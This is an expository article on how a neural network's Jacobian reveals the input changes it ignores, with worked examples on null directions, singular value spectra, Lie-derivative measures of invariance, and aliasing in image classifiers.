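# What a neural network's Jacobian reveals about the input changes it ignores, and how training can impose chosen invariances

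## What does a network's Jacobian say about the inputs it ignores?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. The logits change a lot under some changes to the input and hardly at all under others. A function is invariant to a transformation of its input if its output stays the same under that transformation. A classifier of handwritten digits should be invariant to a shift of half a pixel or a tilt of two degrees, and we can check whether a given network is by examining its derivatives.

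A network's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of first derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If the matrix maps a direction to zero, a small input change in that direction leaves the output unchanged to first order. Researchers use the Jacobian to test for invariances they expect and to search for ones they do not. They also add penalties on it to the training loss to make a network ignore chosen changes. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposite faults that make this work practically important. Image classifiers can be oversensitive, changing the predicted class after a change too faint for a person to notice, and undersensitive, keeping the same prediction after a change obvious to any person.

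### The matrix and its directions

Take a network f with P inputs and M outputs. Its Jacobian J at an input x has M rows and P columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Each row is the gradient of one output. If v is a small change to the input, then

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + Jv.

The definition in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) requires the error of this approximation to shrink faster than the length of v does. For a linear function f(x) = Ax, the Jacobian is A at every input and the rule is exact at any distance. Networks are not linear, so the matrix generally differs from one image to the next. Networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are piecewise linear. Their Jacobian does not exist at the boundaries between pieces, but these boundaries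 have zero volume in the input space (Agarwala, Dees and Lowman, 2022, *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*).

*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), which applies Jacobians to theories of consciousness, describes the singular value decomposition of such a matrix in three steps: rotate the input space to new axes, stretch or shrink along each axis, and rotate into the output space. The stretch factors are the singular values. The corresponding perpendicular input directions are called the right singular vectors, or just singular vectors here, and there is a matching set on the output side.

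A network's sensitivity in a unit direction v is the length of Jv. If v is a singular vector, this length is its singular value. Otherwise, the squared sensitivity is a weighted average of the squared singular values, including any zeros. The Frobenius norm measures total sensitivity and is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries of J. A null direction is one with Jv = 0. Researchers usually also study nearly null directions, which requires choosing a cut-off.

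### A worked example

Let f = x1² + x2², and take the input (3, 4), where f = 25. The derivatives are 2x1 and 2x2, so J = (6, 8). Its only non-zero singular value is 10, and the corresponding singular vector is (3, 4)/5, the direction of the gradient, which points directly away from the origin. The perpendicular direction (−4, 3)/5 is null, since 6 × (−4/5) + 8 × (3/5) = 0.

The first-order rule predicts that a unit step along the gradient takes f from 25 to 35, and that a unit step along the null direction leaves it at 25. In fact the first step ends at (3.6, 4.8), where f is 36, and the second at (2.2, 4.6), where f is 26. Both predictions fall short by 1, which is the square of the step length, and the error fades quickly as the steps get shorter:

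| Step length | f after a step along the gradient | f after a step along the null direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 26.01 | 25.01 |
| 0.01 | 25.1001 | 25.0001 |

Moving in the gradient direction changes f 11 times as much as moving in the null direction with the longest step, and 1,001 times as much with the shortest.

The inputs where f is 25 form a level set, here a circle of radius 5. The null direction at (3, 4) is tangent to that circle, so a straight step along it leaves the circle. For example, a step of (−4, 3) ends at (−1, 7), where f is 50. Rotating (3, 4) about the origin by any angle keeps it on the circle, so f stays at 25. The rotation starts in the null direction, but f is exactly invariant to the rotation and invariant to the straight step only to first order.

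We can't tell these cases apart, or identify which invariance a function has, from its value and Jacobian at a single point. The function g = 6x1 + 8x2 − 25 also equals 25 at (3, 4), and its Jacobian there is also (6, 8). Its level set is a straight line, so steps of any length along (−4, 3) leave its value exactly unchanged, but rotating (3, 4) a quarter turn about the origin changes the value from 25 to −25.

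In general, a function's gradient is perpendicular to its level sets, and Balasubramanian and colleagues give a short proof. Along any smooth curve inside a level set, the output is constant, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative is the dot product of the gradient and the curve's direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to the curve. They add that where the gradient of a single output is nonzero, the level set has one dimension fewer than the input space.

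The argument also works in reverse. If the direction of travel is null at every point of a path, the output is the same at the end as at the start, so first-order invariance along the whole path gives exact invariance between its endpoints. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) uses this in an algorithm that finds the null directions at the current input, takes a short step along one of them, and recomputes the Jacobian before the next step. The default step length is 1 divided by the largest singular value, which is 0.1 at (3, 4) in the example. A hundred steps of length 0.1 around the circle, each along the null direction at the current point, raise f only from 25 to 26. Covering the same distance in a single straight step of length 10 raises it to 125.

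Finite steps along a set of inputs with equal output can drift off it when the set is curved. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) gives an example in which these sets are curves even for a shallow network, one with very few layers. Shorter steps follow a curve more closely but require more computation. Balasubramanian and colleagues, who also trace level sets in finite steps, add a small correction after each step to restore any confidence the classifier has lost.

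### Counting the null directions

The shape of the Jacobian sets a minimum number of null dimensions, because a matrix with M rows has at most M non-zero singular values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a common kind of classifier maps them to 1,000 logits. At every image, at least 149,528 dimensions of the input space are therefore null. This minimum doesn't depend on training, so it also holds for a network with random weights or one trained on wrong labels.

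A narrow layer inside the network further limits how many non-zero singular values the Jacobian can have. Agarwala and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an input through a small middle layer and then try to rebuild it, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. If the middle layer has 10 units, the Jacobian from input to reconstruction is a 784 × 784 matrix with at most 10 non-zero singular values, so at least 774 dimensions are null whatever the weights are. They caution that missing dimensions far from the training images show only that the autoencoder captures few dimensions there, and that the data may well have more.

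Finding that this network ignores some directions is therefore uninformative without knowing which directions it ignores and how its sensitivity to them compares with a baseline. Random directions are a poor baseline for strong claims because they are nearly null themselves. On average, at most 1,000/150,528 of the squared length of a random direction in the 150,528-dimensional input space, about 0.7 percent, lies outside the null directions. Low sensitivity to rotation means little unless it is compared with the network's sensitivity to other changes of the same size and with the same network's sensitivity before training.

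Another reason to compare the trained network with the untrained one is that low or high sensitivity to a change that never occurs in the data may be an accident of the starting weights. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) examines which part of the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the output comes from training. Because the later layers have only received activations of the kind that real data produce, training builds up the rows of this Jacobian from past activations, on top of a random component left over from the initial weights. The response to a perturbation that points away from the data still depends on that random component. The paper's experiment with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, is consistent with this account. Over training, the Jacobian lined up with the main directions in which the activations vary.

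### Two ways to lose a direction

A network is a chain of layers, so by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, each evaluated at the values that reach that layer. This lets us find the layer at which an ignored input direction is mapped to zero.

Suppose a network has three inputs, two hidden units and one output, with h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x3 and y = h1. Its Jacobian is (1, 1, 0), which maps both (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to zero and so does not show that the network ignores them for different reasons. The first direction raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount, which changes neither hidden unit. The second changes h2, but the output does not depend on h2. Retraining only the last layer could therefore make the output respond to x3, but could not make it respond to the difference between x1 and x2, because the first layer discards that information.

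*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) borrows two measures from control theory. It approximates the network around a given input by two matrices, B from the inputs to the hidden units and C from the hidden units to the outputs. One measure scores how easily the input can change each hidden unit, and the other scores how strongly each hidden unit affects the output. In the small example, the sums of squared entries in B are 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, while those in C are 1 for h1 and 0 for h2, so the input can change h2 but h2 doesn't affect the output.

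A later layer can also cancel a change that reaches it through several units, and examining those units one at a time would not reveal this. If the output were h1 − h2, it would depend on both units, but moving the input along (1, 0, 1) would change both by the same amount and leave the output unchanged.

A real network often suppresses an input change only partly, and the amount depends on the input. A ReLU has slope 1 when active and slope 0 when inactive, as Balduzzi explains, so an inactive unit blocks every small change that reaches it. For another image, the same unit may be active and let the change through. Attenuation also compounds across layers, so if three successive layers each halve a perturbation, an eighth of it remains. A small derivative can mislead in several ways. For example, a saturated unit passes on almost none of a small change, even if a larger change to its input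 would matter a great deal.

### Rotation, tangent vectors and generators

To ask whether a network ignores rotation, one needs the direction in pixel space that corresponds to rotation. Put the origin at the centre of the image and write I(a, b) for the brightness at horizontal position a and vertical position b. If the picture begins to turn anticlockwise, the brightness at that point changes at the rate

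b × ∂I/∂a − a × ∂I/∂b.

Each pixel value has one such rate, and the list of these rates is the tangent vector of rotation at that image. Its entries are zero in a patch of even colour and large where a sharp edge far from the centre sweeps across a pixel.

A single rule gives the tangent vector of every image. If the transformation acts linearly, the rule is to multiply the image by a matrix, the generator G. For points in the plane, the generator of rotation has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (3, 4) by this matrix gives (−4, 3), the null direction of the worked example before scaling to unit length. Rotating a point x by a finite angle θ can be approximated by n small steps, each of which replaces the current x with x + (θ/n)Gx. The result approaches the true rotation as n grows. On a grid of pixels, G takes differences between neighbouring pixels, and the result only approximates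 true rotation.

The tangent vector at x is Gx, so the first-order test for rotation invariance at x is whether JGx = 0. Tangent Prop, a training method from 1991, penalises this product. For f = x1² + x2², the test gives −2x1x2 + 2x1x2, which is zero everywhere. For the linear function g, it gives 8x1 − 6x2, which is zero at (3, 4) but 14 at (4, 3), so testing at the second input distinguishes g from f.

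When the test succeeds at every input, the invariance is exact. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any family of transformations that small steps along its generators can reach. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (Otto, Zolman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a finite set of conditions can therefore replace infinitely many transformations when the family is connected, meaning that a continuous path links every transformation to the one that changes nothing. Shifts and rotations of a flat image need three conditions, two for the shifts and one for rotation. These conditions don't cover mirror reflection, because no series of small rotations and shifts turns a picture into its mirror image.

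Sometimes the output should change with the input. If a photograph is rotated, a network that outlines the objects in it should produce outlines rotated by the same angle. This property is called equivariance, and invariance is the special case in which the output should not change at all. The same derivative test works for equivariance if we subtract the expected change in the output from JGx and check that the result is zero.

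These results don't determine which invariances a network should have. Otto and colleagues point out that written characters keep their meaning when they are shifted or enlarged but not when they are rotated, since a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. A digit classifier should therefore be invariant to small rotations but not large ones. A derivative is a natural measure of this local invariance, whereas the theorem describes exact invariance, which would be undesirable here.

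### Products without the matrix

The full Jacobian of the classifier with 1,000 logits has about 150 million entries and differs for every image. We can answer most of the questions above with only the product of the Jacobian and a vector, which software can compute without building the full matrix.

A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, gives the response of all the outputs to one input direction, v. To compute it, the program runs the network forward and carries a perturbation along with the activations. The perturbation starts as v, and each layer's derivative transforms it in turn until it becomes Jv at the output. A vector-Jacobian product, uᵀJ, gives the gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights u, with respect to every input. To compute it, the program runs the network forward, storing the intermediate values, and then works backward from the last layer to the first. Training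 by backpropagation uses vector-Jacobian products.

By Blondel and Roulet's count, computing either product takes about twice as many operations as running the network once. Measured times differ more between the two methods. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the forward method typically takes 1 to 3 times as long as running the network and the backward method 5 to 10 times, though these figures vary a great deal between programs. The backward method also needs memory that grows with the number of layers.

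Computing the whole matrix J takes one forward product per input, which gives it column by column, or one backward product per output, which gives it row by row. For the image classifier, that means 150,528 forward products or 1,000 backward ones. Testing one suspected invariance takes only one product. Gruver and colleagues' published code for rotation defines a function of the angle θ alone, which rotates the image by θ and then runs the network. The code then takes one Jacobian-vector product of that function at θ = 0, without forming J or the generator as a matrix.

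### Derivatives with respect to the weights

The same software also computes derivatives with respect to the weights. These describe how the output for a fixed input changes as the weights change, and training algorithms use them to update the weights. Derivatives with respect to the input describe how a finished network, with its weights fixed, responds to different inputs. For a single layer f = Wx, a small change v to the input changes the output by Wv, whereas a small change V to the weights changes it by Vx.

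A network's weights also have null directions, which are easy to confuse with invariances to input changes. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) computes the Jacobian of a small, untrained digit classifier's predictions on the whole test set with respect to its 4,810 weights. About 600 of the singular values are extremely small. Changing the weights along the corresponding directions barely affects the predictions for those digits, but these directions don't show which changes to a digit the network ignores. The paper also studies the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the initial ones, which describes the training process and has no input directions either.

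## How many directions does a trained network respond to?

The number of outputs sets only an upper limit on how many singular values can be non-zero. A classifier with ten logits might respond about equally to ten perpendicular input directions, or strongly to one and barely to the other nine. The Jacobian's spectrum, the list of its singular values from largest to smallest, distinguishes these cases. The Jacobian changes from input to input, so a network can respond to a few directions at each input but to many more across a dataset.

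### Total sensitivity near the training data

In an early large survey, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian but not its spectrum. They trained thousands of fully connected image classifiers, some with 65 layers, on four datasets and mostly kept those that labelled every training image correctly. They then averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over the test images. If we add independent noise of variance ε to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε times the squared norm, so the norm measures average sensitivity over all directions.

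Networks with smaller Jacobian norms tended to classify new images better. Norms tended to be larger in networks trained on random labels, and in networks that computed each weight update from the whole dataset instead of from small batches. They tended to be smaller in networks trained on shifted copies of the images. The number of weights predicted performance on new images less well. Of 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, very few overfitted because of their size, and a network of the largest size generalised best. Other researchers had already begun to penalise the norm during training.

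Novak and colleagues also tested how sensitivity varies between inputs. They took a network that fitted MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and moved its input around an ellipse through three training digits. Between those digits, the ellipse passes through blends that don't look like real digits. The Jacobian's norm was much lower near the training digits than between them.

Part of this contrast may come from confidence. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that is nearly certain about its training digits will therefore have a small probability Jacobian there, even if its logits are as sensitive as anywhere else. In the same survey, the norm of the logits' Jacobian predicted test performance less well. But confidence is not the whole explanation, because Novak and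 colleagues also found that ReLUs switched on or off less often where the path passed near the training digits, and these switches do not depend on the probabilities.

### The spectrum at a single input

The Jacobian's Frobenius norm doesn't show how many input directions a network responds to, since one singular value of 10 and four singular values of 5 both give a norm of 10. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports the singular values themselves for a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values. It finds that typically only 10 to 15 singular values are significantly above zero, and over 99.5 percent are effectively zero.

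The architecture alone accounts for many of the directions the network ignores. The paper uses the Jacobian of the last hidden layer before the logits, so the number of non-zero singular values is limited by that layer's width, not by the ten classes. In its fully connected CIFAR-10 network that layer has 1,024 units, so at least 2,048 of the 3,072 input dimensions, or two thirds, are null whatever the weights are, even before training. If the count of 10 to 15 sizeable values comes from this network, though, they are only about 1 to 1.5 percent of the 1,024 that could be non-zero, and the layer's width does not explain that. The logits' Jacobian could have had at most ten non-zero values, so a similarly small count there would have meant little.

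The number of classes may still explain the count of directions. During training, the error reaches these 1,024 units only through the ten sets of weights that lead to the logits, so training probably shapes the layer's response mainly along about ten directions. Repeating the measurement on a dataset with 100 classes would test this.

The evidence for the count is also thin. The paper states it in one sentence, gives no cut-off for "significantly non-zero", and refers to an appendix whose experiments use MNIST. The MNIST network has 784 inputs and 512 units in its last hidden layer, so at most 512 singular values can be non-zero, and all 512 are. The spectrum flattens only around the 300th to 400th value. The number of directions this network responds to therefore depends heavily on the chosen cut-off.

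The ranking of directions is more informative than the count. *Neural Expansion* measures how far a digit can move along each singular vector before the predicted class changes. After one pass through the training data, the distance was about 7 in every direction. After 50 passes, it averaged 11.5 and was longer along directions with small singular values than along those with large ones. The paper also finds that the gradient of the loss, the direction that raises the error fastest, often has 80 to 95 percent of its projection in the top five singular directions. For differences between pairs of real images, the share is typically 20 to 40 percent. A random direction in 784 dimensions has on average only 0.6 percent of its squared length in those five, so real images differ disproportionately in directions to which the network is sensitive.

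These spectra are hard to compare directly with those of untrained networks, because the size of an untrained network's Jacobian depends on its depth and starting weights. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the largest singular value of a network with random weights can grow or vanish exponentially with depth. If every layer stretches a perturbation by 10%, 50 layers enlarge it by a factor of about 117. Dividing each spectrum by its largest value removes this difference in scale, so their shapes can be compared.

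It is unclear how training changes the relative sizes of the Jacobian's singular values. *Neural Expansion* reports that the singular values of its MNIST network fall off more slowly after training than before, which would mean that the network responds to more directions. Another proposal, in an appendix, is that training shrinks the small values further while the large ones may grow. The evidence for this is the distances to a change of class, which also depend on the winning logit's lead over the others. The comparison is also between the network after one pass and the network after 50, so both accounts could be true of different stages of training.

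### Denoisers, whose Jacobians reproduce their outputs

An image denoiser returns a clean image the same size as its noisy input, so its Jacobian is square and the number of outputs doesn't force any null directions.

Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the biases, the constants that each layer normally adds, from a ReLU denoiser. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number a multiplies its output by a as well, so f(ay) = a f(y). Differentiating both sides with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives

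J(y) y = f(y).

Multiplying the Jacobian at the noisy image y by y gives exactly the denoised image. Wang, Mohamed and colleagues had shown the same for ReLU classifiers in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix* (2016). They deleted the rows of each weight matrix that belong to inactive units, then multiplied the reduced matrices together. The identity does not hold for functions in general. For example, for x1² + x2² at (3, 4), the Jacobian times the input is 50, twice the output.

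Row i of a bias-free denoiser's Jacobian lists the weights with which the network combines the noisy pixels to produce output pixel i. The Jacobian's singular value decomposition describes the same computation using patterns the size of the image. For each input pattern, or right singular vector, the network computes how much of it the noisy image contains, multiplies that amount by the singular value, and adds that much of the matching output pattern to the result. Mohan and colleagues found that the Jacobian was close to symmetric, so the input and output patterns were nearly the same. Most singular values were near zero, and the patterns with large ones looked like features of the image. At higher noise levels, fewer singular values were large.

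If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the Jacobian of the denoiser with the least mean squared error is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ². When a singular value is near zero, the uncertainty about the clean image in the corresponding direction is much smaller than the noise. The denoiser removes a small change in that direction because the change is almost certainly noise.

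In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) trained two denoisers on separate sets of face photographs to test whether these patterns depend on the particular training images. With about 100,000 images in each set, the two networks computed nearly the same function, so memorising individual photographs cannot explain what they learned. The patterns were waves that followed the contours of the image and oscillated in its smooth regions. Denoisers also used such patterns for artificial image classes in which other patterns would have worked better, which suggests that the architecture and training method influence which patterns a network uses.

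### From one input to a dataset

A denoiser's patterns change with the image, and so do a classifier's singular vectors. Wang and colleagues built a matrix to measure this variation. They took the gradient of one network output at each of 10,000 validation images and stacked these gradients as the rows of a matrix, 10,000 × 784 for MNIST and 10,000 × 3,072 for CIFAR-10. At a single image, one output has one gradient and so at most one non-zero singular value, but the stacked matrix can have as many as there are input dimensions. If the gradient points the same way at every image, only one singular value is non-zero. The more the gradient's direction varies between images, the flatter the spectrum of singular values becomes.

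Wang and colleagues summarised the shape of the spectrum by dividing each singular value by the largest, then adding up the largest tenth of the results. On CIFAR-10 this score rose from 5.99 for fully connected networks with one layer to 21.40 for those with four. On MNIST it rose from about 4 to about 7.7. The score increased whether they fixed the number of hidden units or the number of weights. These scores are far below the possible maximum, about 307 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for MNIST. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had much flatter spectra than fully connected ones.

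The deeper networks were also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, with 56.3 percent for four layers against 53.9 percent for one. This is compatible with the survey by Novak and colleagues, in which the better networks were less sensitive, because Wang's score measures only how much the gradients' directions vary, not their overall size. A network can respond weakly to changes in each image and still respond to different changes in different images.

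Multiplying Wang's matrix by its own transpose and dividing by the number of images gives the average gradient outer product. For n inputs, it is

(1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ,

and for a network with several outputs, JᵀJ takes the place of each term. If v is a unit vector and A is this matrix, vᵀAv is the network's squared sensitivity to v, averaged over the dataset. A direction has an average of zero only if it is null at every input.

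This is a much stricter condition than being null at one input. The function x1² + x2² has one null direction at each point other than the origin. Its gradients at (3, 4) and (4, 3) are (6, 8) and (8, 6), and the average outer product over these two points has eigenvalues 98 and 2, so no direction is null at both. Over points spread evenly around the circle of radius 5, both eigenvalues are 50. The function is invariant to rotation, but the average does not show this because the null direction changes with the input. The average gradient outer product can reveal fixed directions that a network ignores, such as an irrelevant pixel, but can miss transformations whose tangent vectors differ from image to image.

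In *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found that in trained networks, WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, correlates closely with the average gradient outer product taken with respect to that layer's input. Some of this follows from the chain rule. If f(x) = g(Wx), each gradient is Wᵀ∇g, so the average is WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of ∇g with itself. Both matrices therefore map to zero any direction that W maps to zero. The match for the remaining directions is an empirical finding. The researchers also used the average gradient outer product to choose which inputs a kernel machine, a learning method without layers, should weight heavily, and the kernel machine then learned features much as networks do.

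Averaging the Jacobian itself is simpler, but positive and negative entries can cancel. Around the circle of radius 5, the average Jacobian of x1² + x2² is zero even though the gradient has length 10 at every point. An average Jacobian can be interpreted only if the Jacobian barely varies from input to input. The same restriction applies to averaging Jacobians in language models.

In *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025) trained autoencoders on the lowest-energy states of a physical model in which electrons hop between sites in a row and repel each other when two share a site. For six sites, the encoder compresses 18 measured quantities into 5 numbers. Over 10,000 states, the standard deviations of the Jacobian's entries added up to only about 16 percent of the sum of their mean sizes. The encoder is therefore almost linear on these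 data, and one can read its average Jacobian much like a table of weights. It responds most to the electron density at each site and to how often two electrons share a site, and much less to the correlations between neighbouring sites.

The middle layer has 5 units, so at least 13 of the 18 input dimensions are null, and counting null directions would only recover a number that the researchers chose. Varying the layer's width does provide evidence about the physics, because the reconstruction error dropped sharply when the width reached one less than the number of sites and did not improve beyond that. Each state depends on one potential per site, but adding the same constant to all the potentials does not change the state, so the number of degrees of freedom is also one less than the number of sites. A small Jacobian entry is weaker evidence here than it looks, because the measured quantities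 are correlated and the encoder could get information about one from another.

### Directions lost to the architecture and directions missing from the data

A network may ignore a direction because its architecture cannot respond to it, or because nothing in training built up a response. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give a three-pixel example of the architectural kind. A filter with weights θ1 and θ2 slides over the pixels x1, x2 and x3, and the network averages the two results:

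f = ½(θ1x1 + (θ1 + θ2)x2 + θ2x3).

Along the direction (1, −1, 1), the change is ½(θ1 − θ1 − θ2 + θ2) = 0 for every choice of weights, so training cannot make the network respond to it. With one output and three inputs, each network of this form has at least two null dimensions, but (1, −1, 1) is the only null direction they all share.

To find such directions in larger networks, Movahedi and colleagues averaged the gradient outer product over random inputs and 10,000 networks with different random starting weights. For a fully connected network, the result was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the architecture favours no direction before training. For convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the eigenvalues covered a wide range. Components that can cause this include pooling, which averages neighbouring values, and skip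 connections, which carry a layer's input past it.

Their geometric invariance hypothesis holds that training changes a network's sensitivity only in directions where this initial average is large. They tested it on two classes of points that form concentric circles in one plane of a high-dimensional space, with random noise in all the other dimensions. A sufficiently wide fully connected network can learn to separate the circles however the plane is oriented. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, succeeded when both axes of the plane had large initial averages, but when one axis had a small average, it used the noise to fit the training points and failed on new ones.

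In a linear model f = θᵀx trained by gradient descent on squared error, every update to θ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training never changes θ along a direction perpendicular to all of them. The trained model responds to that direction exactly as it did before training, which means it has not learned to ignore it. For example, if a pixel is zero in every training image, the data never change its weight, although a penalty on the size of the weights would shrink it.

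*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* reports that hidden-layer Jacobians align with the main directions of activity. The same argument explains this alignment. CIFAR-10's ten outputs limit the Jacobian to at most ten directions, but that limit can't account for the alignment, since ten random rows would spread over all the directions of activity rather than favour the main ones. The alignment is only partial, as it takes substantially more of these directions to capture a given share of the Jacobian's variance than the same share of the activity's variance. One reason is that the Jacobian also depends on later weights, which can amplify directions in which the activity varies little.

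Movahedi and colleagues combine the two influences in one formula. S is the sum of each training input's outer product with itself, and G is the initial average gradient outer product. They prove that, at the start of training, the average gradient outer product changes in proportion to S for a very wide fully connected network with one hidden layer, and in proportion to GSG for a simple linear convolutional network with pooling. The architecture thus filters the data's effect on the network's sensitivity. For larger networks, this is a conjecture that their experiments support. On CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and other objects, the changes early in training matched GSG better than S in the convolutional networks and the transformer. In the fully connected network, S and GSG matched the changes equally well.

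A further experiment removed the influence of the data by using artificial inputs that varied about equally in every direction. Movahedi and colleagues made the label depend on a single direction and changed which direction that was. The fully connected network did about equally well with all of them, while the other architectures did worse when the initial average for that direction was small, so these preferences must come from the architecture. They are also a matter of degree, since ResNet18 could fit training points that it had failed to fit in a shorter run when it was given more data and correspondingly more updates. Even so, its test accuracy in related experiments remained higher for the same directions. The experiments cover small image datasets and networks with a few million weights.

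Movahedi and colleagues prove that the initial change in the average does not depend on the labels if the network's last layer starts with random weights centred on zero. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the early changes still followed GSG. Because a network trained on meaningless labels begins in the same way, agreement between a network's sensitive directions and the main directions in its data is weak evidence that it has learned which changes matter for the task.

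## How is a suspected invariance measured?

A more direct method is to choose a change in advance, such as rotation, and test whether the network ignores it. At a single image x, we check whether JGx, the network's response to the tangent vector of rotation, is zero. The network's score is the average squared length of this response over many images.

### From one image to a score

Gruver and colleagues base their measure on the Lie derivative, the rate at which a function departs from a symmetry as the transformation begins. For rotation, their code differentiates the network's output with respect to the angle. If the output is itself an image, they rotate it back by the same angle before differentiating. A classifier's outputs have no orientation to undo, so its Lie derivative is JGx. Their local equivariance error is the squared length of the Lie derivative, divided by the number of outputs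 and averaged over images. Otto and colleagues use the same derivative to recover unknown generators and to penalise broken symmetries during training.

Squaring the derivatives before averaging them prevents positive and negative values from canceling. For the linear function g from the earlier example, JGx is 0 at (3, 4) and 14 at (4, 3), so the error over these two inputs is (0² + 14²)/2 = 98. Over the circle of radius 5, the derivatives average to 0, but their squares average 1,250.

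### Tracing the error to a layer

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so the error can be divided among the layers. If h is the first layer and f is the rest of the network, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J_f (Lh)(x),

where L is the Lie derivative and J_f is the Jacobian of f at h(x). The second term is the first layer's own error after the later layers have amplified or damped it. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one such term per layer.

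These terms can cancel. Suppose the first layer has an error of 0.2, which the second layer triples to 0.6, and the second layer adds its own error of −0.5. The total is 0.1, although the sizes of the contributions add up to 1.1. Gruver and colleagues report the sizes, so their breakdown shows where errors arise but not how much fixing one layer would reduce the total.

In the convolutional networks studied, much of the error for shifted images came from nonlinearities and from downsampling, which moves the activations onto a coarser grid. In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most error, and the other nonlinear layers contributed the rest evenly. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts.

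Each layer's share of the total error depends on an assumption about how its activations should transform, but the total doesn't, because the assumed rule cancels between neighbouring terms. If rotating the image both rotates a layer's activations and mixes its channels in a predictable way, the layer is equivariant, but a test that allows only for the rotation will report an error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure in another recent measure, SEIS, whose equivariance score drops for networks in which rotation mixes channels. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer method beyond images, to changes in a signal's sampling frequency.

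### Aliasing

Gruver and colleagues attribute most of these errors to aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely. A row of 16 values can represent waves of up to 8 cycles. If a layer keeps only every second value, the remaining 8 can represent waves of up to 4 cycles. A wave of 5 cycles then has the same values at those 8 positions as a wave of 3 cycles running the other way.

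If the image shifts by one step of the coarse grid, an eighth of the row, the true wave advances by 5/8 of a cycle and its replacement goes back by 3/8. These are the same point in the cycle, so the error doesn't show. If the image shifts by half a step, the true wave advances by 5/16 and the replacement goes back by 3/16. These are half a cycle apart, so the layer's values have the opposite sign from those equivariance requires. Tests that shift by whole steps miss this error, but a derivative detects it. Gruver and colleagues prove that each wave contributes to the squared error in proportion to its squared amplitude times the squared change in its frequency, which here is (−3 − 5)² = 64.

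Nonlinearities cause aliasing too. A ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the resulting sharp corners contain higher frequencies that the grid may be too coarse to represent. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard spread, can break equivariance in another way. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that such a layer preserves equivariance to sub-pixel translations only if it computes the spread over the positions in the image. Vision transformers usually compute it separately for each patch, which may account for part of their error, though the paper leaves transformers to future work.

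### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs. More accurate models had smaller errors for shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the other models, including transformers, even though convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, which might be expected to help with shifts. The same held for rotation and shearing.

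Training and scale mattered more than design changes meant to reduce the error. Blur-Pool, a filter that removes high frequencies before downsampling, reduced the error by less than a larger model, more data or a better training recipe did. One such recipe blended and spliced training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts. Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer on randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14 percent of the test digits, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 percent for networks with rotation symmetry built in.

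The networks did not fully generalize to other images. Errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images unlike any in training. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers.

The models' confidence may confound the correlation with accuracy. Gruver and colleagues differentiate the class probabilities, so a more confident model could appear less sensitive to every change, as in the survey by Novak and colleagues. Two of Gruver and colleagues' other results suggest that confidence isn't the whole explanation. A general drop in sensitivity would also have reduced the error for stretching, but that error had no clear relation to accuracy. The trend also appeared when they counted how often a 10-pixel shift changed the predicted class.

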